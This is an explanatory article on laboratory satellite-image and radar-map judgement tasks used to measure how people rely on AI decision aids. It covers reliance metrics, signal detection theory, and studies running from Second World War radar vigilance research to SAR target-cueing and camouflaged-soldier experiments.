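# Satellite-image and radar-map judgement tasks in the study of human reliance on AI decision aids

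## What the tasks ask people to do and how reliance is measured

Satellite-image and radar-map judgement tasks are laboratory exercises modelled on military work. A participant looks at an overhead picture or a radar display and decides whether it contains something of military interest, such as a missile launcher, an installation or a hostile ship. An AI aid, called an automated aid in older studies, gives a recommendation, label, highlight or alarm, but the participant makes the final decision. Researchers use the tasks to measure reliance, the extent to which a person's decisions follow the aid. A human check on an aid is worth having only if the person catches some of its errors without rejecting too much of its good advice, and researchers use the experiments to find out when people do this.

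### The two jobs and their laboratory versions

An imagery analyst searches pictures taken from above. The U.S. Army's *Geospatial Intelligence Imagery Analyst*, a recruiting page, lists identifying military installations among the duties and describes imagery from photographic and electronic sources. The U.S. Space Force's *Geospatial Intelligence Analyst* stresses tiny details, unusual activity and possible threats. Some of the pictures come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground from an aircraft or satellite by day or night and through cloud. A vehicle in a SAR image may appear only as a cluster of bright spots, so the analyst has to learn to interpret such clusters.

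A radar operator usually judges contacts, the objects the radar has detected, by position, speed and heading without seeing them. The U.S. Navy tells recruits that its Operations Specialists track, classify and evaluate contacts and make recommendations to their supervisors. The scene changes as the operator watches, and a contact that looked harmless a minute ago may change course.

A single display can combine the two kinds of work. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) outlines a system for guarding a military camp, in which an airborne sensor films several square kilometres and software colours conspicuous movements on a grey map. The software labels one movement as a fast-driving vehicle and raises the threat level once it detects weapons and the vehicle heads for the camp. A side window lists the features behind the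 rating and the system's confidence. This is an example of transparency, which means information about why an aid gave its advice or its level of confidence in that advice. The officer can act or wait for more information.

Researchers reduce such work to a testbed, a task with known right answers in which they can vary the aid and measure how people use it. The main advantage is that researchers decide whether a scene contains a launcher, so they can tell whether a participant was right to accept the aid's label. In the field, nobody may ever learn whether the shape under the trees was a launcher, which would leave no way to judge the analyst's decision.

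Researchers can also adjust a task's difficulty. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, wanted participants whose unaided skill lay between that of a weak aid and a strong one. They adjusted their pictures, which showed factory products as vertical bars, until five people in a pretest scored almost exactly midway between the two aids. Artificial tasks like this one suit lay participants and let researchers control confounding factors, as Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, though the results may not carry over to real applications.

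Researchers often simulate the AI aid, which lets them control its errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and found that seven simulated the AI. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, used a simple simulation. Their participants judged whether a square of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue, with a split of about 52 to 48. For each image, a program drew a random number from a bell curve centred on +1.5 for orange and −1.5 for blue. The aid answered orange if the number was positive and blue if it was negative. This made the aid right 93% of the time, and its errors were unrelated to how hard the image was for a person.

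An aid that is 93% accurate gives wrong advice on about seven of the 100 aided images in Bartlett and McCarley's main block, so any estimate of how one participant handles wrong advice rests on only those few images.

### One trial, in two forms

A participant might have to decide whether a satellite image contains a launcher. In what reviewers call the concurrent form, the advice appears with the image. For example, the image has a box around one corner and the word "launcher", and the participant presses one key for yes or another for no. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used this form with circles and ellipses instead of launchers. Participants looked at a cross for between half a second and a second. A shape then appeared for at most two seconds, with a small avatar above it suggesting a category, and participants received feedback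 after they answered. One avatar was right on 82% of trials and another on 50%, which is no better than guessing between two options. The same people also did the task without an avatar in a separate session.

Studies often differ slightly in when they show the advice. Bartlett and McCarley showed it for one second before the image, while Wiczorek and Meyer showed it one second after the image appeared. In all of these studies, the participant answers once, with the advice already in view.

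Showing the advice together with the image resembles how many aids would work in use. It also lets the advice affect how a person searches, for example by drawing the eye to a marked corner and away from the rest of the picture. Researchers can compare aided with unaided performance, and can split the aided trials by whether the advice was right. Response times also help. Zhang and colleagues found that participants answered more slowly when the advice was wrong, which suggests that they often noticed the conflict. But researchers cannot recover the answer that a participant would have given to the same image without advice. A participant who presses "launcher" when the aid has wrongly labelled the image "launcher" may have deferred to the aid, or may have made the same mistake independently.

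This ambiguity also affects which participants' data researchers keep. Zhang and colleagues dropped four of their 36 participants for scoring below half on difficult shapes when the reliable aid was wrong, taking the low scores as a sign that these people were not engaging with the task. They may have been right, but a participant who trusted the aid completely would produce the same scores. The rule may therefore have removed the strongest cases of reliance, which many such experiments are designed to measure.

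An answer-first trial (reviewers call it sequential) avoids this problem. The participant sees the image and commits to an answer, then sees the advice, then keeps or changes the answer. The researcher has a first answer, the advice and a final answer for every image, and can see whether the participant changed the answer and whether the change was an improvement. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets did a target-identification task this way, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used an answer-first design and four used the concurrent one, with some papers including both.

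Asking people to answer before they see the advice also has drawbacks. When the first answer already matches the advice, the trial provides almost no evidence about reliance, so the useful data come mainly from disagreements. A more serious problem is that everyone has to inspect the image before help arrives, so the experiment cannot detect operators who would otherwise accept whatever the screen marks without looking. People may also defend an answer once they have committed to it. Answer-first trials are therefore good evidence about how people weigh advice against a judgement they have already formed, but weaker evidence about whether they would have formed one without being asked.

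### Four cells, and what to divide by

Each trial has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the aid was right and whether the person's final answer agreed with it. As a hypothetical example, a participant judges 100 images with an aid that is right on 80 of them.

| | Advice followed | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid right (80 images)** | Justified reliance: 72 | Underreliance: 8 |
| **Aid wrong (20 images)** | Overreliance: 12 | Justified rejection: 8 |

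Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe behaviour, not motives. Automation bias, a tendency to let the aid's output replace one's own checking, can cause overreliance. Algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, can cause underreliance. But people may also reject correct advice because they trust their own judgement more, or because a shadow in the image misleads them. Some studies still count every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion.

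Suppose the trials were answer-first and the participant's first answers were right on 60 images: 48 of the 80 where the aid was right, and 12 of the 20 where it was wrong. After seeing right advice, the participant corrected 24 of 32 first errors. After seeing wrong advice, the participant abandoned 4 of 12 right answers. On the other eight images with wrong advice, the participant had made the aid's mistake before seeing the advice, and stayed with it. All of the following are then defensible as "the overreliance rate":

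| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, out of all images with wrong advice | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Right first answers abandoned, out of all right first answers that met wrong advice | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| Wrong advice followed, out of all images on which the person agreed with the aid | 12 of 84 | 14% |
| Wrong advice followed, out of all images | 12 of 100 | 12% |
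| Right first answers abandoned, out of all images where first answer and advice differed | 4 of 44 | 9% |

Every row describes the same participant giving the same answers, so the figures differ only in how they are calculated. Part of the spread comes from the eight shared mistakes, which are included in the 60% figure but not in the 33% figure. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view, in which a shared mistake counts as overreliance, and a newer one, which they credit to Schemmer and colleagues, in which such trials are excluded because the advice changed nothing. The rest of the spread comes from the different denominators. The 12% figure could not have exceeded 20%, because the aid was wrong on only 20 images. A study with a more accurate aid will therefore tend to report a lower figure of this kind, whatever its participants are like.

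The 9% follows the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, but 32 of its 44 disagreements come from images where the aid was right and overreliance was impossible. A less skilled participant would get more of those images wrong at first and so have a lower overreliance rate, even if they treated wrong advice the same way. The 33% figure is therefore better for comparing people or groups of different ability.

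Underreliance also depends on which trials are counted. It is 8 of 80 (10%), or 8 of 32 (25%) if the count includes only first errors that correct advice could have fixed. The same is true of the switch rate, the share of trials in which a person changes their first answer after seeing the advice. Here it is 28 of 100, but many researchers count only trials with an initial disagreement, which gives 28 of 44, or 64%. Because the switch rate includes both good and bad changes, a high rate may be desirable when the aid is good.

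Aids that raise alarms or mark possible targets need two further terms, because people can treat an alarm and its absence quite differently. Compliance is acting on the aid's alarm. Reliance on silence is taking the absence of an alarm to mean that no target is there; the older literature confusingly calls this just "reliance". *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016), a review from the US Army Research Laboratory and a Navy research centre, reports that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, since people start to verify each alarm before acting. Missed targets reduce reliance on silence, and people go back to watching the raw display. The review recommends behavioural measures like these over trust questionnaires, because people sometimes report high trust in a system and then work by hand, or report low trust and use it anyway.

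### Signal detection theory

An observer's percentage of right answers depends on both their skill and how much evidence they choose to require before saying "target". Signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s, separates the two. A "target" answer is a hit if the image contains a target and a false alarm if it doesn't. In the theory, each image gives the observer some amount of evidence. These amounts form one bell curve for images without a target and another, centred higher, for images with one. The curves overlap, so the observer sets a cutoff and says "target" when the evidence exceeds it.

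Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 is guessing. Response bias, the observer's readiness to say "target", is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves:

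c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means that a person readily says "target", and a positive c means that they are cautious about saying it. Suppose three analysts each judge 100 images with a launcher and 100 without. The first reports 69 of the launchers and raises 31 false alarms. The second, who is more eager to say "target", reports 84 and raises 50, and the third, who is more cautious, reports 50 and raises 16. All three have a d′ of about 1, but their values of c are 0, −0.5 and +0.5. An aid that led the first analyst to respond like the second would increase the number of launchers found without improving the analyst's ability to tell images with a launcher from images without one.

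Hit or false-alarm rates of exactly 0 or 100% would make z infinite, so researchers correct for them. Bartlett and McCarley added half a response to every count. Such corrections can change d′ noticeably when a cell has only a few trials.

Wiczorek and Meyer also used response bias, c, to measure compliance and reliance on silence more finely. They computed c for each participant working alone, on trials with an alarm, and on trials without one. Compared with working alone, the drop in c after an alarm is the compliance score, and the rise after silence is the score for reliance on silence. Unlike a count of alarms obeyed, both scores account for each person's bias without the aid.

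Cutoff shifts can also be compared with an ideal. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) work through an example in which a person and an aid each have a d′ of 1, a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and the aid's own cutoff is low. Alone, the person should set the cutoff at −0.69. After an alarm it should fall to −1.32, and after silence it should rise to 0.31. The ideal reliance on silence (a shift of 1.01) is larger than the ideal compliance with alarms (0.63) because, when an aid raises alarms readily, its silence is more informative than its alarms. In experiments, people generally shift their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough. The ideal cutoff also depends on the base rate, the share of images that contain a target.

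The same calculation can be applied to reliance. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* treats right advice as the signal, so following right advice is a hit and following wrong advice is a false alarm. Here, d′ measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and c measures their tendency to agree. The invented participant above, who followed 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong, has a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −0.8, which indicates some ability to spot bad advice but a strong tendency to agree.

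### The best that a person and an aid could do together

To know whether someone has used an aid well, one needs a standard for what was possible. Suppose that the person and the aid each have a graded impression of the image, a strength of evidence and not just a yes or no, and that their random errors are independent. The best rule adds the two impressions, each weighted in proportion to its source's d′. The sensitivity of the pair is then

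d′(team) = √(d′(human)² + d′(aid)²)

If a human with a d′ of 1 gets a weight of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2 gets a weight of 2, target and empty images lie 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 units apart in the weighted sum. The random errors partly cancel, so their combined spread is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, and the pair's d′ is 5/2.24, or about 2.24. With no response bias and equal numbers of target and empty images, the pair is right about 87% of the time, against 69% for the human alone and 84% for the aid alone. The gain is smaller if the human and the aid tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both misjudge one type of shed.

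A yes-or-no aid gives its user less information, because the user cannot tell a confident "launcher" from a marginal one. By Meyer and Kuchar's calculation, the highest d′ this pair can reach falls to about 2.06. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), sets out the steps. After a "yes" from an aid that is right 84% of the time, the ideal user lowers the cutoff by about 1.7 standard deviations, and after a "no" raises it by the same amount. This user detects 84.8% of targets and raises false alarms on 15.2% of non-targets, which is about 85% correct and less than one percentage point better than the aid alone.

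Cruder habits do worse. Bartlett and McCarley compared their participants with a range of models for combining two judgements, and applying some of these to the same pair gives the following:

| How the pair reaches its answer | d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 1.00 | 69% |
| Coin toss whenever the two differ | 1.45 | 77% |
| Aid's answer on a random 84% of images, human's on the rest | 1.81 | 82% |
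| Aid alone | 2.00 | 84% |
| Yes-or-no aid, used ideally | 2.06 | 85% |
| Graded evidence, equal weights | 2.12 | 86% |
| Graded evidence, ideal weights | 2.24 | 87% |

A person who sides with a better aid in only half of their disagreements scores seven points lower than if they had let the aid decide, though an even split feels fair. With a poor aid, too much trust worsens a good observer's performance. Meyer and Kuchar found that the possible gains are largest when person and aid are about equally good, and that the margin for error is narrow when they are not.

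Real participants score in the lower part of such a table. Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with 113 students and an aid whose d′ was 3. The aid's advice raised the students' sensitivity by about half a point but left it about a full point below the ideal. The closest match was the model in which people take the aid's answer on a random share of trials equal to its reliability, but the students may not have been doing this, because their response biases fitted none of the models closely. They did not detectably benefit from seeing the strength of the aid's evidence as a number rather than just "orange" or "blue", so they apparently did not use the information that separates the last rows of the table from the yes-or-no ceiling.

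*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports that people worked with an aid similarly inefficiently when matching faces, consistent with earlier results from visual search and target detection. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 participants fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when following advice would have helped them most.

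## Photo interpretation and radar target cueing, 1940s to 1990s

### How well people did alone

In research for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts late in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial. Their task was to press a key whenever it made a double step, which it did only occasionally. After the first half hour they missed noticeably more double steps. This decline in people's ability to notice rare signals during a long watch is one reason to give them an alarm.

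Photo interpreters had a different problem. They had a still picture to study, but they often reported things that were not there. *Human Factors Studies in Image Interpretation* (Martinek and Sadacca, 1961) introduced a US Army research programme on interpreters' work. Most earlier research had tried to improve the pictures. The Army's researchers accepted that interpreters would sometimes have only poor pictures, and looked for better ways to select interpreters and organise their work.

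The photographs came from real missions, many from the Korean War, so the researchers first had to establish what they showed. For the battlefield scenes, experienced interpreters studied historical records and then the pictures. Two more interpreters checked their answers, and instructors from the Army's intelligence school checked them again. If the three groups could not agree on an object, answers about it counted as neither right nor wrong. The rule was sensible, but it removed the most ambiguous objects from the scoring, and interpreters in the field have to deal with those too.

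In one experiment, 109 newly trained interpreters searched good photographs of a North Korean convoy with 14 identifiable vehicles. They only had to give broad labels such as "truck" or "tank". In the first 15 minutes they averaged 7.5 correct identifications and 6.5 wrong ones. Another 15 minutes added 0.9 correct and 1.7 wrong, so about half of their identifications were wrong by the end. Some groups received a second view of the convoy from a different angle at the halfway point. These groups then made almost twice as many new errors as the others, with no significant gain in correct identifications.

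Interpreters had some sense of when they were wrong. In another of the experiments, 59 interpreters rated each identification as positive, probable or possible, and were more confident in the ones that proved right. Most of their errors were reports of objects with no military significance, rather than confusion between one kind of target and another.

The same 59 people took part in an early test of how outside information affects interpretation, which Anthony Castelnovo ran as part of Martinek and Sadacca's programme. Everyone received the same photographs and the same list of things to find, but one group also read an intelligence tip. For an airfield, the tip was that a tank battalion had moved in. More people in the tipped group reported tanks during the first 50 minutes, but the difference was no longer significant by the end of the 75-minute exercise. For a city scene, the tip was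 that enemy units had occupied the area's many hospitals, and the tipped group reported more hospitals throughout. Castelnovo argued that hospitals are hard to verify from the air, so interpreters could not check this tip against the picture as they could the one about tanks. The analysis compared how many people reported each object, not how many were right, so it does not show whether the tips caused errors.

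*Effect of Photo Degradation on Interpreter Performance* (Jeffrey, 1973) measured how small scale, haze and blur affected interpreters' ability to identify military targets. A search of military film archives had found these to be the most common defects. Technicians took 13 good photographs and printed each in 13 versions, with scales from about 1:2,000 to 1:12,000. They fogged the film to imitate haze and moved it during exposure to imitate blur. Each photograph had about 15 circled places, of which roughly eight contained targets. Trained interpreters, most of them recent graduates, judged whether each circle contained a target and named any they saw. Jeffrey analysed the answers of 26 interpreters.

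They classified 80% of the circles correctly on the best prints and 62% on the worst, which were small and hazy. A single defect made little difference to this score, but haze or blur on a small-scale print reduced it sharply. Naming the targets was harder, partly because a correct name had to include details such as a truck's tonnage. They got 56% of the names right on the best prints and 19% on the worst.

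The 80% combines two very different rates. On the best prints, the interpreters correctly judged 94% of the circles with targets but only 67% of those without, so they called one empty circle in three a target. These averages correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9 and a response bias (c) of about −0.5, a strong readiness to say "target". Jeffrey had deliberately circled rocks, wet patches and tree crowns that interpreters often mistake for equipment, which would have raised the number of false alarms. The circles themselves may also have added to the false alarms by suggesting that there was something inside them.

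On the three worst kinds of print, recognition of real targets fell by 24 to 28 percentage points, and correct rejection of empty circles fell by 11 to 21. These figures don't really support Jeffrey's view that the decline on poor prints came mainly from false targets. Interpreters mistook empty ground for targets even on good prints, and on poor prints they also began to miss real targets.

Jeffrey's interpreters checked places that someone had already marked, so they did not have to search. Their task was much like checking the output of software that marks nearly as many false targets as real ones. Radar researchers were soon studying such aids.

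### How radar patch maps work

A radar measures an object's distance by timing its echo. To distinguish two objects side by side, it needs a narrow beam, which would normally require an antenna far wider than an aircraft can carry. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) instead sends pulses from many points along the flight path, and a computer combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them. The shift in an echo's frequency as the aircraft moves past gives the object's position along the path. In the resulting image, each pixel's brightness depends on how strongly that spot on the ground reflected the pulses. A patch map is a SAR image of one chosen area.

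*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), describes the radar on the F-15E, an American strike aircraft. Its sharpest standard map was 0.67 nautical miles wide, with pixels 8.5 feet across. An experimental version was half as wide, with pixels of 4 by 6 feet. The launcher for a Scud, a Soviet-designed ballistic missile, is 43.5 feet long, so it would span about five pixels on the standard map and 11 on the experimental one.

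A vehicle's bright spots on a radar map change when it turns, because metal surfaces that face the radar are bright and others may be dark. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) points out that the map shows the ground as if from directly overhead, but the radar illuminates it from the side, so anything tall casts a shadow where the radar receives no echo. Trees also produce strong reflections and shadows, and a few scattered pines can look much like a group of parked vehicles.

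### How many false alarms an aid can have

Target cueing means marking the places in an image where an algorithm has found a possible target. It can save time if the marks are good, but the user has to inspect and dismiss every false one. Several American studies tried to find out how many false marks people could tolerate.

In a 1980 experiment summarised by See and colleagues, D. C. Fulkerson asked observers to find missile sites, depots, convoys and armoured battalions in SAR images. The aid always marked the true target, along with one, four or eight false ones. Observers were faster and more accurate with the aid than without it only when there was one false mark. Their results with four false marks did not differ significantly from those with one, so the aid stopped helping somewhere between one and four false marks or slightly above four. Observers said that more than four false marks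 distracted them but too few were disconcerting, and they were most comfortable with a number in between.

A US Air Force simulation programme called RAM/ACE gave a sharper answer in 1986. By See and colleagues' account, its operators designated the right target with the following probabilities:

| Aid | Probability of a correct designation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Cues with three false alarms per image | 0.67 |
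| Cues with one false alarm per image | 0.90 |
| Cues with no false alarms | 0.93 |

Two extra false alarms removed the aid's entire benefit, while eliminating the last one made no significant difference. The programme's researchers advised designers to aim for at most one false alarm per screen. The test conditions ranged from a manual low-resolution radar to a sharper radar with cues, so the comparison among the three aids may be more reliable than the comparison with no aid.

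Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991), in *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, instead asked users for their opinion. Observers looked at infrared images on which symbols marked possible targets. They judged 16 simulated aids, which combined four hit rates (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) with four levels of false alarms. After rating an image, they could learn how good the aid was by comparing the image with one that showed where the targets really were. They had 30 images per aid to judge its tactical value.

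Only two aids scored above 50 out of 100, and none scored above about 60. Those two had hit rates of 70% and 90%, with no more than one false alarm per image. In a second experiment, reducing false alarms further did not raise the ratings. Becker and colleagues concluded that once false alarms are this rare, designers gain more by improving the hit rate. The similarity to the RAM/ACE threshold is reassuring, but the observers gave ratings rather than making decisions, and the experiment did not test whether they would have found more targets with the better-rated aids.

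Aids that named a target helped people more than aids that marked its position. In 1990 and 1991, Navy researchers showed people infrared images of seven classes of ship, with a suggested class that was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. See and colleagues report that people identified ships more accurately with the aid overall, though in the second study only the 70% and 90% aids gave a significant improvement. Even the best aid saved only about 0.3 seconds. In a similar 1991 experiment by S. R. Adams, the gain was largest when the aid was accurate and the image was badly distorted.

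A 1996 experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty was an early test of transparency. Participants looked for targets among black silhouettes and could ask the aid for more information about each object it had marked. One version gave the closest match, a second added a confidence rating, and a third listed the three closest matches in order. Participants did best with the list of three when the aid was accurate, but the list produced the worst results of any aided condition when the aid raised many false alarms. Most participants said that under time pressure they would prefer a single match with a confidence rating.

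### The search for Scud launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds from large trucks called transporter-erector-launchers. The launch was impossible to hide, but the truck could leave within three to five minutes. See and colleagues cite a report that there was no evidence that even one mobile launcher had been destroyed, although much of the terrain was open and barren.

This made faster searching a priority for the US military. Software that picked out the most likely spots would help an aircrew with only a few minutes to search several radar maps. The long-term aim was full automation, but the algorithms of the time could not handle the variety of backgrounds and vehicle positions, and loosening their criteria produced too many false alarms. So for the near future, the software would mark places for the crew to judge.

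In early 1995 the Air Force flew a modified F-15 radar over a test range in Florida where it had parked three vehicles. They were a working Soviet Scud launcher, a German MAN truck chosen because it resembled the launcher in size and layout, and a smaller Zil communications van. See and colleagues used the radar maps to test whether cueing helped people find the launcher.

Their 12 observers, ten men and two women aged 23 to 48, were volunteers from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. None had operational experience with radar, but nine had taken part in earlier laboratory studies with SAR images. The other three were new to the task. Before starting, they all learned that the best sign of the vehicles was three bright spots close together, and that the launcher's most distinctive feature was its length.

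Each observer completed 360 trials, 180 with cues and the same 180 image presentations without them. The images came from 87 real radar maps, 11 of which also appeared as mirror images, so some were repeated. They showed three kinds of ground. The "open" site was grass and sand, and at the "treeline" site the vehicles stood on a road beside tall trees. The "sparse" site was the most cluttered, despite its name, because it had low bushes and scattered pines that produced bright spots and shadows across the map.

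The cues came from an unfinished version of real software, which found pixels that stood out from their surroundings and grouped them into regions. A final stage was meant to classify these regions, but there were too few images to train it. The software found from zero to 51 regions per image. Because earlier observers had disliked large numbers of false alarms, See and colleagues displayed only the four strongest regions, as white boxes on a green map. In a third of the aided trials, all four boxes were on empty ground. In another third, two boxes marked the launcher and the MAN truck, and in the rest, three boxes marked all three vehicles.

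The observer clicked where they thought the launcher was and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They could click inside or outside the boxes, and could switch the boxes off. A click counted as correct if it fell within ten pixels of the launcher's centre. The table gives the percentage of correct clicks, with average confidence in brackets.

| Cues | Open | Treeline | Sparse | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
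| None | 95% (5.1) | 80% (4.2) | 63% (3.1) | 79% (4.1) |
| Four boxes, all images | 94% (5.0) | 83% (4.5) | 62% (3.8) | 79% (4.4) |
| No vehicle marked | 100% (5.1) | 61% (4.0) | 51% (2.5) | 71% (3.9) |
| Launcher and truck marked | 95% (4.9) | 91% (4.9) | 53% (4.3) | 80% (4.7) |
| All three vehicles marked | 86% (5.0) | 96% (4.6) | 82% (4.6) | 88% (4.7) |

Overall, the boxes raised confidence but did not change accuracy, sensitivity (1.8 with and without them) or the time taken for a correct answer (about 5.5 seconds). This fits the RAM/ACE result, because even the better images had three false alarms by the strict standard of marking only the launcher, and the earlier operators had also gained nothing at that false-alarm level.

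See and colleagues then compared the three kinds of cueing with the unaided trials. When all the boxes were false, accuracy was eight points lower than with no aid, and correct answers took 8.3 seconds. When the boxes marked all three vehicles, accuracy was nine points higher. They concluded that an unreliable aid can be worse than no aid.

That conclusion is plausible, but the sets of images being compared may also have differed in difficulty. Each image had only one pattern of boxes, because the software either had or had not picked out the vehicles in it, so the last three rows of the table come from different sets of images, while the first row averages them all. Software that looks for bright spots will tend to miss vehicles that reflect weakly, and people may struggle to see those vehicles with or without boxes. The 100% in the open site suggests that the sets did differ, since useless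 boxes are unlikely to have improved anyone's accuracy.

Good boxes may have helped and bad ones harmed by about the same amount, or the boxes may have done little and some images may have been easier. The observers saw every image both with and without boxes, so comparing aided and unaided trials separately for images with good boxes and images with bad ones could have distinguished these explanations. The overall comparison covers the same images with and without boxes, so it is good evidence that this aid, as a whole, did not help people find the launcher.

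The increase in confidence, which comes from the same fair comparison, is more worrying than See and colleagues thought. They considered it a benefit, reasoning that confident operators are preferable to hesitant ones who perform equally well. But the boxes also weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. Without the aid, the observers' confidence fell from 5.1 to 4.2 to 3.1 as their accuracy fell from site to site. With it, observers at the sparse site were almost as confident when the boxes marked two vehicles as when they marked three (4.3 against 4.6), though they were right 53% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second. A commander who used an operator's confidence to decide whether to attack would therefore have had a less reliable guide with the aid than without it.

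It is also unclear why a third correct box should matter, since the launcher had a box in both cases. See and colleagues suggest that operators trust an aid more if its mistaken boxes at least contain vehicles. A simpler possibility is that three neighbouring boxes marked the cluster observers had learned to look for, so they only had to choose the longest vehicle in it.

### A launcher in every image

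The software had processed only images that contained the vehicles, so the observers saw no empty images. They knew that a launcher was always present and had only to say where it was. The study therefore cannot answer several of the most important questions about a cueing aid.

Every image contained a launcher, so the results cannot show how often the boxes would lead someone to report a launcher where there was none. The d′ of 1.8 describes how well people picked the launcher from an assumed three candidates, not how well they told images with a launcher from images without one. Every aided image had four boxes, so the results also cannot show how much people rely on the aid when it marks nothing. The score does not distinguish a wrong click inside a false box from a wrong click elsewhere, so even the errors on badly cued images are not a direct measure of overreliance.

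Knowing that a launcher was present also gave observers a reason to keep looking. If all four boxes looked wrong, the launcher had to be somewhere else, and at the sparse site they took 14.5 seconds on average to find it in such cases. An aircrew would not know whether to keep looking or move to the next map. Most maps in a real search would also be empty. If one map in 100 contained a launcher and a crew reported one on 5% of the empty maps, the crew would make about five false reports for every real launcher, even if it never missed one.

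See, Schneider and Kuperman did include images without a launcher in their companion study of 1998, but they gave people no aid. Their ten observers were closer to the real users. Nine were airmen, and the group included pilots, weapons system operators and radar navigators, although only two worked with SAR at the time. They judged 312 simulated radar images, each shown five times, with pixels of 2 or 4 feet and between 15 and 135 trees. About three-quarters of the images contained a launcher, alone or with up to three M-548 cargo carriers as look-alikes. Others contained only a cargo carrier or no vehicle. Observers first said whether a launcher was present and how sure they were, and if they said yes, they clicked on it. A response counted as a hit only if both the yes and the click were correct.

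Participants had a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, and nobody reported a launcher in an image without vehicles. Extra look-alikes slowed them down but did not reduce their accuracy or confidence. When they correctly reported that a launcher was present, they clicked on a cargo carrier instead only 0.5% of the time. The task was harder when there were more trees, or when the launcher pointed directly towards or away from the radar, which made its length less obvious.

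These scores probably overstate how well a crew would do. The images were simulated, the vehicles were never behind trees, and hits rose from 90% in the first round to 99% in the fifth, though the individual differences between rounds were not significant. The look-alike was also a poor match for the launcher, because it was less than half as long and had tracks instead of wheels. Schneider and Kuperman chose it because it was a standard test for recognition software. Observers had little trouble with it, which suggests that people and algorithms may make different mistakes. People and algorithms might therefore do better together, but neither experiment tested this by showing cues on a mixture of empty and occupied images.

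## Hidden soldiers and tanks in photographs, about 2000 to 2012

Around 2000, psychologists began to run experiments with decision aids that did mix images with and without targets, though the images were much simpler than radar maps. Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University in Oklahoma and her colleagues used slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post. About half of the slides showed one camouflaged soldier, who was obvious in some and hard to find in others. The rest showed only terrain. Students saw each slide for about three-quarters of a second and decided whether it contained a soldier.

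The students had a simulated aid called a contrast detector. The researchers told them it scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. It displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

This made the testbed cheap because nobody had to fly a radar over a test range. Each student could judge about 200 slides. With a simulated aid, researchers can also pair the same photograph with correct advice for one participant and wrong advice for another. This can settle whether the badly cued images were harder to judge, a question that See and colleagues' radar experiment left open.

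### Advice before the answer and after it

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, compared two sets of these experiments. In the first, students saw the aid's verdict before they answered. Each student's aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and the student knew which. Students had no time limit and rated their confidence on a five-point scale after answering. The researchers told them that missing a soldier was as serious as reporting one who was not there.

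The students' error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that students were more prone to overreliance than to underreliance, whichever of the three aids they had.

These figures come from a signal detection measure of how well the students' responses separated slides with a soldier from slides without one, so they are not simple shares of wrong answers. Roughly, 0.27 means that, for a random pair of slides of each kind, both with wrong advice, a student would have rated the empty one as more likely to contain a soldier 27% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and always following the aid would give 100%, so the students resisted much of the bad advice. How much harm the bad advice did is hard to judge without knowing how they would have done alone. If their unaided error rate was 0.20, for example, wrong advice added 0.07 and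 right advice removed the same amount.

Which failing causes more errors also depends on the aid's accuracy. If one treats the two figures as ordinary error rates, a student with the 90% aid would make about five errors in 200 slides after wrong advice and 23 after right advice. With the 60% aid, the student would make about 22 and 16. So even if people are more likely to err when a good aid is wrong, they may make most of their errors when it is right.

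In the second set of experiments, students answered and rated their confidence before they saw the aid's verdict. After 200 slides, some of them learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The researchers then offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and each student chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count. Of the students who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own decisions. The report also describes a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, in which 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had. When asked to justify their choice, 23% of the students in one of the experiments wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

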